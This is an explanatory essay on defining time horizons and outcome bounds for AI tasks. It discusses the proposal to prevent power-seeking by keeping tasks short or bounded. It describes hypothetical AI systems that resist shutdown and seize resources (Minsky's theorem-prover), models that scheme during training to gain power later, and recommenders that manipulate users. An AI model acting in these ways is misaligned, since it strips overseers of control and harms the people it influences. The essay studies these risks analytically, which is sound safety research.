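# Defining the horizon and outcome bounds of real-world AI tasks

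## Episodes, rewards and power

In AI safety research, the horizon of a task is a limit in time, and an outcome bound is a limit on which effects count towards the task or how large they may be. Both ideas are part of a proposal to keep capable AI systems from seeking power over people by giving those systems only short-sighted or bounded work. The reasoning is that an AI system that spends ten minutes repairing a program has no use for money, extra computers or political influence, because none of them would help within the ten minutes. Whether this reasoning holds depends on what "short" and "bounded" mean, and researchers have defined these words inconsistently. Most of the definitions use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

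### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), a set of course slides, uses the example of chess, where the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. The reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Each game is an episode, a run of steps with a beginning and an end, after which the board is reset. The slides treat a dialogue the same way, with everything said so far as the state and the next word or sentence as the action. A coding task also fits if the state is the contents of the files, the actions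 are edits and commands, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass.

The agent's rule for choosing is its policy. It assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts it so that the choices which lead to reward become more likely. In chess it would be a mistake to look only at the reward for the next move, since giving up a queen earns nothing at the time and may win the game ten moves later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onwards:

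$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count now. A win forty steps from now counts in full at $\gamma = 1$, for about 0.68 at $\gamma = 0.99$, for less than 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and for nothing at $\gamma = 0$, which textbooks call myopic. A chess player with $\gamma = 0$ that is rewarded only at the end of the game would have no preference among its moves until a single move could decide the result.

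So there are already two ways to cut off the future. An episode ends abruptly, while a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards fade. (Where an episode ends as far as training is concerned is a harder matter than chess suggests, because the designers' choice of unit does not settle it.)

Reward is also easy to confuse with the agent's goal. Training uses reward to adjust the policy, but the trained agent may steer towards something else that was correlated with reward during training. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI, therefore uses "reward" for what the training environment gives and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximize. Saying that an agent "wants" or "cares about" something doesn't have to imply that it has feelings. It can mean that the agent's choices steer towards that outcome when circumstances change.

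### Why unlike goals favour the same means

An agent that aims to prove theorems, one that aims to win at chess and one that aims to get a factory's deliveries out on time have unrelated goals, but each will do better if it stays switched on, because it can't pursue its goal after someone shuts it down. More computing time would also help all three, as would money, which buys computing time and much else. An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to stay on, since staying on is useful whatever its goal is.

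The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of this pattern in 2012, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Much of the concern about advanced AI draws on this thesis. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses it to raise the concern that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic.

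The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave an old and extreme example of this logic. As Turner (2022) retells it in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, an AI agent with the objective of proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing hardware, because more hardware raises its probability of success. The agent has no malice. It may correctly predict that people would object, but its objective doesn't include their objections. In Turner's view, its designers can't rely on switching it off, because plans that avoid shutdown score higher and an agent cleverer than its designers would have prepared for the attempt.

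The example is useful because the task is modest. The agent is asked only for a proof, which is finite. But the objective sets no deadline or budget, and the probability of success can nearly always rise a little further, so a task that is small in the everyday sense can still leave unlimited use for power.

### Power as the ability to reach many outcomes

"Power" in this argument needs a definition that does not depend on any one goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives power in this sense, and a person in physical restraints has very little of it. To measure the power of a state $s$, they take a spread of possible reward functions $R$, work out the best return the agent could achieve from $s$ under each, and average the results:

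$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of the best policy for the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the present state's reward, $R(s)$, because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

To illustrate the definition, suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, each one step away, the average would be 9/10. The calculation doesn't depend on a particular goal, and the gain comes entirely from having more states to choose from.

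Another approach is to count goals, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) do in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They use the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three endings: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. An agent that values death at 10, one fruit at 5 and the other at 0 walks into the ghost. If we swap the value of death with that of either fruit, the agent stays alive to get that fruit. Every assignment of values that favours death thus has two reshuffled versions that favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli extend this count well beyond perfect optimizers, to decision procedures whose choices shift suitably when their parameters change.

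Power in this sense does not by itself mean power over people. An agent could put itself in a better position to save whales, and most people would welcome that. Conflict arises because resources such as computing hardware and money are scarce, so whatever one agent holds is unavailable to everyone else, and because the people who might switch an agent off are among the obstacles to its plans.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for concern conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first claim may be true, but it doesn't imply the second, because agents have several goals at once and may refuse to sacrifice some for others. It gives even less support to the third. By analogy, Thorstad has many uses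 for money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it.

He replies that stories like Minsky's assume an AI with only a primitive grasp of instructions, which is no longer true of language models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner had anticipated this argument, answering that an AI may know perfectly well what people meant and still not act on it. Turner seems right about this, because one model's answer to a hypothetical question is good evidence that it can recognize the moral problem but much weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do under heavy pressure to succeed.

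Thorstad's objection to the counting argument is harder to answer. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as internal processes that count sheep, which the agent can move among freely but never leave. If this "Dreamland" is big enough, counting outcomes implies that most goals favour entering it. That may be true, in which case the danger has an easy remedy. Or a sophisticated agent might see the sheep-counting states as much alike, in which case the conclusion never depended on the number of states. Either way, counting possible goals provides little evidence about which goals training produces. The objection doesn't affect the simpler observation that a theorem-prover must stay switched on to prove anything and can prove more with more hardware.

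### The proposal

The proposal under examination is to use general-purpose AI only on short-sighted or outcome-bounded tasks, so that gaining power would not help it. Its appeal is that an agent with no incentive to gain power needs no scruples to hold it back, so the dispute over whether agents would act on such an incentive matters less.

These limits apply to the task and leave the system's capability unrestricted. One kind shortens the time horizon over which the agent pursues its objective. If the objective of Minsky's theorem-prover covered only what it writes in the next hour, a plan to rebuild the planet would finish far too late to count. An outcome-bounded task instead has an objective that limits which effects count, or how large they may be. The theorem-prover might get credit only for work done on one machine, or might treat a reasonable chance of success as enough. Much ordinary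 work seems possible within such limits. For example, an engineer can check a finished bridge design or piece of software without waiting decades to see how it performs.

The word "bounded" is ambiguous, though. A bound can apply to what happens or to what the agent is trying to bring about.

Suppose an AI system spends ten minutes correcting a date calculation in a widely used software library. The tests pass, a reviewer accepts the change and the session closes. The corrected code may then run in hospitals and banks for twenty years, so its effects are not limited to the ten-minute session, even though the agent may have aimed only to pass the tests. Conversely, an agent on a sealed machine without a network connection might aim to have influence next year and behave well while it waits for an opening. Although its aim is unbounded, its effects are bounded for as long as the seal holds.

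The difference is clearer when the task is to give advice. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to accept a job in another city and gets an answer within a minute. The answer may affect the next thirty years of that person's life, and advice that couldn't change anything would be pointless. A strict bound on what happens would therefore rule the task out. A bound on what the system aims for need not, because the system could try to give an accurate and relevant answer now without trying to steer how the person's life turns out.

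The incentive to gain power depends on the aim. A sealed machine, a spending cap or an enforced stopping time is worth having because it may prevent an agent from getting power, but it does not make power less useful to the agent. A bound on the aim can reduce that incentive, but it does not make the effects small. A short-sighted coding agent might leave a security hole in the library because nobody will exploit it until after the period the agent considers.

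Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly separates limits on what an AI can do from limits on what it wants. Some designs combine the two. One of them, "taskishness", requires an AI to want or try to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organization. Meeting this requirement at every level is demanding. The coding agent's overall task might be to correct one function while a component inside it searches for faster hardware with no stopping point, and the modest task description would then make the agent seem more limited than it is.

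### Two tests for a definition

Anyone defining a short or bounded task has to establish, among other things, whether the definition removes the agent's incentive to gain power. To find out, one can take the agent's aim exactly as the definition describes it and ask whether the agent would achieve it better with more money, more computing time, continued operation or influence over whoever awards the reward. A short time limit alone does not guarantee that the incentive is gone, since some kinds of power become useful quickly.

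The definition must also leave useful work possible. Otherwise the test about power would be trivial, because a machine that never starts gains nothing from power. Turner and Tadepalli give a reason to expect tension between the two tests. Their argument for power-seeking does not apply to what they call a "stubborn" procedure, which makes the same choice whatever its parameters. But nobody could redirect such a procedure to a new job, and people value general-purpose AI largely because they can redirect it. A definition that passes both tests would have to let an agent correct the date calculation and answer the question about the job, and do both well, while giving it nothing to gain from power.

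## Four lengths that share the name "horizon"

Suppose an AI agent spends 20 minutes patching a free software library that opens image files. The library crashes on damaged files, so the agent adds a check, runs the tests and submits the change. Thousands of programs depend on this library, including web browsers and the viewers that hospitals use for X-rays. Most will include the patch within a few months, and some will still be running it in ten years. One could call this task short or long, because "horizon" can refer to at least four different lengths.

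Task duration is how long the work takes. We can count it in steps, in clock time or in the time a skilled person would need, and the answers differ. The agent took 20 minutes, but a good programmer who had never seen the library might need two hours.

The feedback horizon, a property of training, is how long after an action its actual consequences can still change the training update that makes that action more or less likely in future. If training scores a patch as soon as the tests finish, a fault that appears a year later cannot affect the update. If the developers wait a day for a reviewer's verdict, the feedback horizon is a day. An agent that has finished training gets no update from its latest patch, so its feedback horizon describes how it learned from earlier ones.

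The objective horizon is how far into the future the trained agent cares about outcomes. An agent that writes a patch only to make the tests pass has an objective horizon of minutes. Another agent might write the same patch with a longer horizon, because it wants the library to stay reliable for years or wants the maintainers to trust it with more access later.

Finally, the consequence reach is how far an action's effects extend in time, space and number of people, whether or not anyone intends them. For example, the Heartbleed flaw entered the OpenSSL encryption library in a 2012 release, and the public learned of it only in April 2014. By then, much of the web was running the faulty code.

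The gap between effort and effect can be even wider for advice. Suppose a finance minister asks an AI assistant whether to replace the tax on house sales with a yearly tax on land, and the assistant answers in one paragraph. If the answer sways the minister, it may affect for decades what people pay for housing, where builders build and which families move.

The table gives plausible values for both examples. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

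| Length | Library patch | Minister's question |
|---|---|---|
| Task duration | 20 minutes of clock time (2 hours for a skilled programmer) | 10 seconds of clock time (1 hour for an economist) |
| Feedback horizon | 1 day, until a reviewer accepts or rejects the change | 5 minutes, until a rater scores the answer |
| Objective horizon | 20 minutes, if the agent aims only to pass the tests | 5 years, if the assistant aims to make the reform succeed |
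| Consequence reach | 10 years or more, across thousands of programs and millions of users | 50 years or more, across everyone who owns or rents a home |

The objective horizons are the most speculative entries because they depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. An assistant that aimed only to write an accurate paragraph would have an objective horizon of ten seconds instead of five years, and its other entries would stay the same.

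### How the lengths come apart

Recommender systems, which choose what a website shows its users next, can combine a short feedback horizon with a long reach. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model systems that can change the people who judge them. Their "optimization horizon", $H$, is the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward:

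$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, as the user judges it in their state of mind at that step. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total. When $H = 1$, the best policy in one of the paper's examples is always to show clickbait, because it raises the user's immediate engagement. Clickbait also erodes the user's trust, which lowers later rewards, but the sum doesn't include those rewards. A larger $H$ includes them, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

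Lengthening the horizon can also create an incentive to manipulate users. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the conspiracy material at first and scores it −100, but his tastes then change and he scores it +100 at each later step. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the system gains from manipulating Bob only if the horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

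In this model the feedback horizon and the objective horizon are the same number, because the system follows the best policy for $H$. Real training doesn't guarantee this. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the span over which training pressures a model to optimize (the "incentivized episode") from the goals the model ends up with. A model might acquire a goal that extends well past that span and perform well in training because doing so helps it gain power later. Its objective horizon would then be much longer than its feedback horizon.

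Long-term feedback can also produce a short-term aim. If developers reward a coding agent for how its patches fare over a year, the agent might learn the rule "never leave a function without a test" and follow it without regard to next year. It could meet that aim the same afternoon it wrote the function.

A quick action can also have a long feedback horizon. Developers could in principle wait five years to see how the land tax worked out before rewarding or penalizing the model for the paragraph that recommended it, even though the paragraph was quick to write. Few would wait that long, because the model would be obsolete by then.

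### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known use of "horizon" in current AI research refers to task duration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean, and relies on expert estimates or trial runs where it lacks reliable times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. We can write such a curve as

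$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

The time horizon thus measures difficulty. METR warns that it is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't measure total labour. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones.

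(METR also uses the word for something that isn't a length of time at all. Its "expenditure horizon", according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement for the same money. In METR's first trial the estimates ran from $0 to $3,300.)

The figures have risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that the confidence interval for this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little left to establish its upper limit. In May 2026 METR added an estimate of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and noted that measurements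 above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

Requiring greater reliability shortens these horizons. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar for software anyone must depend on. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success is about 4 hours. That figure and the model's 50% horizon both fit the curve above with $\beta = 1$, which predicts about an 89% chance of success on a two-hour task like the library patch. This prediction is for the kind of task METR uses, and the odds can still differ from one two-hour task to another. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

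The human times are a further source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the spread between individual people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

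METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers less tidy work inside the company. In October 2026, agents there succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon on such internal work at about 16 minutes. He puts Google's at about 9 minutes. These numbers come from different models and tasks, so their ratio to METR's four hours isn't a precise correction, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a benchmark horizon applies to ordinary work.

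METR has been extending its tests in this direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is its next large update, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

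Even with better tasks and more exact human times, the time horizon would be uninformative about consequence reach. Suppose thousands of programs use one copy of the image library every day, while another copy sits in a practice folder that nobody will open again. A bug found in both copies needs the same repair, which takes a skilled person two hours. The formula predicts the same chance of success for each repair because $t$ is the only fact about the task it includes, even though the first repair affects millions of people and the second affects nobody.

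METR's method favours tasks with very little reach, because self-contained exercises are easier to score fairly. An exercise might take a skilled human sixteen hours, but nobody needs the agent's work once METR has recorded the score. The minister's paragraph might take an economist an hour. A rule that limited AI systems to tasks below a set number of skilled-human hours could therefore allow the paragraph and forbid the exercise.

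### Whether effects ever end

The table lists the reach of the minister's answer as "50 years or more", and it is hard to justify replacing "or more" with a date. Philosophers have met this problem with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. If the consequences go on for centuries, it seems nobody can know whether any act is right.

J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics*, answered that remote effects usually dwindle to nothing. If he is right, ten or twenty years could be a reasonable estimate of the library patch's reach, and a designer could ignore later effects.

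James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argued that many effects grow instead. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The story is far-fetched, but its mechanism is ordinary. Which child a couple conceives depends on which sperm reaches the egg, and a small change in timing is enough to produce a different child. That child will affect the timing of other people's lives and perhaps have children too, so the differences multiply over generations.

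The library patch could easily set this off. A radiologist whose image viewer no longer crashes gets home ten minutes earlier, and so do some of the library's many other users. The land tax would do it on a larger scale, by changing who lives near whom. Lenman's argument shows that there is no natural date after which a designer can assume the effects are over, and it makes Smart's ripples look like a poor description of what happens. It doesn't prove that effects last forever. They might end with the last creature they could affect, and some acts may leave no lasting trace.

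Part of Smart's idea holds if we apply it to the consequences people can expect. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts that we can't know which act will have the best consequences, but she denies that this always leaves us without guidance. Helping an elderly person across the road might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, and so might walking past. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out when we weigh outcomes by their probability. Lenman doubted that ignorance entitles us to treat possibilities as equally likely. Greaves replies that this is hard to deny in cases as symmetrical as this one. She seems right, because otherwise whether to help the person would depend on a tyrant we have only imagined.

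She calls such cases simple cluelessness and worries more about complex cluelessness, where we have real reasons to expect the distant effects to favour one option, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that prevents malaria deaths. It may change the size of future populations, and people disagree about whether that would be good or bad.

The children who happen to be born because of the library patch are a case of simple cluelessness, so a reviewer can ignore them. The land tax is a harder case. It might lead to denser cities with cheaper housing, or it might force out older owners and provoke a backlash that discredits tax reform for a generation. An adviser who ended the analysis at five years would leave out later effects that may matter more than anything within that period and that don't obviously cancel out.

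### Which effects a bound can cover

An agent may therefore be unable to do useful work under a rule that forbids it to have any effect after a given date. The rule also needs a baseline, because an effect is a difference from what would otherwise have happened. In studying influence on people, Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that does nothing. They test a constraint that requires the AI system to let a person's preferences and beliefs develop as they would have without it, which is much weaker than a ban on all effects. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this constraint, and a ban on all effects after a given date would be even stricter.

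Workable definitions limit a narrower set of effects: the ones someone could foresee, the ones the agent intends, or the ones its score counts.

A bound on foreseeable effects fits the way we usually judge people. We blame an engineer for a security hole that a careful check would have found, but not if her work happens to lead to the birth of a tyrant. But what is foreseeable depends on the agent. A more capable agent can predict more, so the same rule would restrict it more than it would a weaker agent, and an agent that wanted to avoid the restriction would have a reason not to investigate. Foresight also fails in cases of complex cluelessness, where an adviser can predict that the land tax will change where people live but not whether the change will be for the better.

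The objective horizon is a bound on the effects an agent intends. As with the advice about a job in another city, an agent can still do useful work under this bound, which also affects its reasons for wanting power. The bound is hard to verify because an agent whose objective extends 20 minutes ahead may submit the same patch as one whose objective extends 20 years ahead.

To bound the counted effects, designers list what enters the score. They might count only the test results at the end of the session, or subtract reward for specified changes to the surroundings, as impact penalties do. Other people can inspect such a list, unlike an intention. But anything missing from the list doesn't affect the agent's score, just as lost trust doesn't affect the score of a recommender that counts only the next click. If the score for the minister's question covers only whether each statement in the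 paragraph is accurate, the assistant can get full marks for an answer that never mentions the older owners who would have to sell their homes.

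## Where an episode ends in training

Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" to mean a natural-seeming stretch of time, such as a game of chess, that has a reward at its end and that the designers have decided to treat as an episode. It might be a conversation with one user for a chatbot, or the 20-minute session for the agent that patches the image library. But if the agent's actions in one session can earn it credit in the next, training may push it to plan further ahead than the designers intended.

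Carlsmith's "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. He gives the example of a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July. However the designers divide up the run, its incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update comes late enough to penalize the model for ignoring anything that happens after 1 July. An action on 30 June has only one day in which its consequences can affect an update, and most training methods make the episode much shorter than the run.

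The boundary matters because gaining power usually requires an agent to give up some reward now, perhaps by spending time on getting access to another machine, in order to benefit later. If training never credits the agent with the later benefit, the agent learns only that the effort was a waste of time.

### Which consequences count

Carlsmith stipulates that a consequence counts towards the incentivized episode only if it happens and then influences an update. If a model acts at time 1, receives gold coins at time 5, and gets an update at time 6 that depends on the number of coins, the episode extends at least to time 5. If a supervisor instead predicts at time 2 how many coins the model will receive and updates the model at time 3, the coins at time 5 don't count, even if the prediction is perfect and the update is identical. Under this rule, the incentivized episode ends where the feedback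 horizon ends.

A model can still acquire a beyond-episode goal, and Carlsmith allows that such a goal could help it earn more reward within a short episode. For example, if a company rewards a model today for decisions that look good for long-term profit, the model might earn the most reward by caring about long-term profit.

A commenter on Carlsmith's Alignment Forum post objects that the concept is confused. The commenter argues that we know from the definition only that events after the end of training can't affect the updates. We also know that events within the episode do the incentivizing, but not which goals they incentivize, so the commenter thinks "incentivizing episode" would be a better name. The commenter imagines developers with superb tools for reading a model's internal workings, who reward whatever patterns amount to caring about next year. All the reward arrives today, but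 the commenter thinks it would be odd to deny that this training pushes the model directly towards caring about next year. The commenter compares this to keeping a number small, which also keeps its square small, and sees no important sense in which one effect is direct and the other isn't.

The objection refutes the inference that a short incentivized episode puts no pressure on a model to have longer-term goals, and Carlsmith already concedes much of this with his profit example. But if training scores the library patch after 20 minutes and never revisits it, a scheme that succeeds next month can't be reinforced for succeeding. Training therefore can't find such a scheme by trial and error, though it may still produce an agent that would attempt one.

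Even the narrower claim depends on the training process having the boundary its designers think it has.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's later self

In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this on very simple learners. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is itself one step earlier. It receives these rewards:

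| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent can't observe its previous action.

Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so each step should be its own episode and the agent should learn to defect. Defecting is the intended behaviour in this test because cooperating means giving up present reward to improve a later position, which a short-sighted agent has no reason to do. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cooperate "present" because cooperation would raise the agent's total reward, and "hidden" if the learner wouldn't pick it up even with ample capacity and experience.

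The baseline algorithm, REINFORCE, passed. It makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows, and the agent's whole policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. To see why it learns to defect, let $p$ be the probability that the agent cooperates. Since the agent also cooperated at the last step with probability of about $p$, its expected rewards now are

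$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{cooperate}] = p - 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{defect}] = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Defecting is better by 1/2 whatever the value of $p$. A cooperative past makes both actions look better by the same amount, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer cooperation.

Carlsmith was unsure whether an agent that finds itself in a good position, and so gets more reward than it expected, would reinforce whatever policy got it there. The calculation suggests that for this algorithm it wouldn't on average, because a good position is equally likely whichever action the agent then takes. This assumes that, given the policy, the current choice is independent of the previous one.

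### Two ways to learn cooperation anyway

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth of the agents with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned with a discount factor of zero, and the rewards were unchanged, but agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large and $T$ was small.

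One reason is that selection operates over a longer time than the learning inside each agent. With an interval of ten steps, an agent that cooperates throughout gets 0 on the last step, while one that defects throughout gets −1/2. Performance on the last step determines which agents survive, so selection copies the cooperator. Learning steadily pushes every agent towards defection, but selection can reverse this change faster than it builds up. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for selection to copy. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection procedure with one that maximized the sum of an agent's last $T$ rewards. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than one.

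With population-based training, however, cooperation appeared even when $T = 1$, where no selection step looks at more than one reward. Here the cause is a correlation between what an agent does now and what it did before. The paper illustrates it with five agents that are all cooperating and receiving 0:

1. One agent, A, switches to defecting. It cooperated at the last step, so it now gets 1/2, the best score. Selection copies it over another agent, B.
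2. A defects again and gets −1/2 because of its own earlier defection. B defects for the first time and gets 1/2, since B's environment still holds the benefit of its earlier cooperation. Selection copies B over A, which changes nothing because both are defectors.

In the next step, A and B both get −1/2 while the three cooperators get 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors with cooperators. A few steps later, all five cooperate again. An agent benefits once from defecting, but one that is defecting now has probably been doing so for a while and used up the benefit.

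The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, each estimate was the action's average reward so far, and the agent tried a random action 10% of the time. If the previous action were equally often cooperation and defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so most of its cooperative steps follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections during a long run of defecting earn −1/2. Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating within each row of the table, but the two averages can still be equal because they weight the rows differently.

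The agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting can then reach a balance. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect, gets −1/2 from the second defection onwards, and the estimate falls until cooperation looks better again. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents settled into cooperating most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other 20, they learned to defect. The effect still appeared in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, although Krueger and colleagues don't claim to prove that it lasts forever.

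Q-learning failed in this way only when the experimenters gave each agent an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this initialization, the agents always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero isn't enough to guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that Q-learning is usually far-sighted.

### Prediction and content recommendation

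The problem can also arise in learners that only make predictions. In a companion test, Krueger and colleagues had a learner predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number but reduces the error on the other at the next step. With ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the learner to reduce its present error, the learner kept predicting close to zero. Adding population-based training often led it to predict more than 0.5, because selection favoured that prediction for its later effect.

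The proposed remedy, "context swapping", runs several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. When an agent cooperates, a different agent receives the benefit, so cooperating gives the first agent no advantage in selection. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the baseline level in most settings, and cooperation was no longer the majority behaviour in the Q-learning runs. With only ten agents and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

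Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, in which a recommender had to predict which of ten types of article a user would click on. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and seeing a topic always increased their interest in it. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by predicting better, or by changing who used the service and what they liked. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

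Krueger and colleagues built this simulation so that users' tastes would change whatever the recommender did, and tested whether selection made the change larger. It did among recommenders of equal accuracy above 60%, but below that level selection was associated with less change. Swapping the recommenders between copies of the simulation made no significant difference to the change in tastes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies diverge. A recommender that has adapted to one audience is moved to a very different one, so the copies are no longer interchangeable.

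This is a serious limitation for advice tasks because people can't be reset. If an adviser has already persuaded one group of users to trust it and another to avoid it, swapping the groups doesn't restore the adviser's starting conditions.

### Language models and their workspaces

These experiments used learners with very few parameters, but the same issue arises with language models. Carlsmith warns against treating the prediction of one token (a word or part of a word) as an episode in a language model's initial training. In the usual design, the model's calculations at one position feed into its predictions at later positions, and training adjusts those calculations to reduce the error on all of these predictions. Training therefore rewards the model for computing information at one position that will be useful at later ones.

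In later training, developers often treat a complete response as the episode. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-response marker, so the episode's length depends on what the model generates. Developers can limit that length. ThinkPrune, for example, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a set number of tokens and tightens the limit as training proceeds. Such a limit controls task duration but doesn't prevent a response from affecting a later one.

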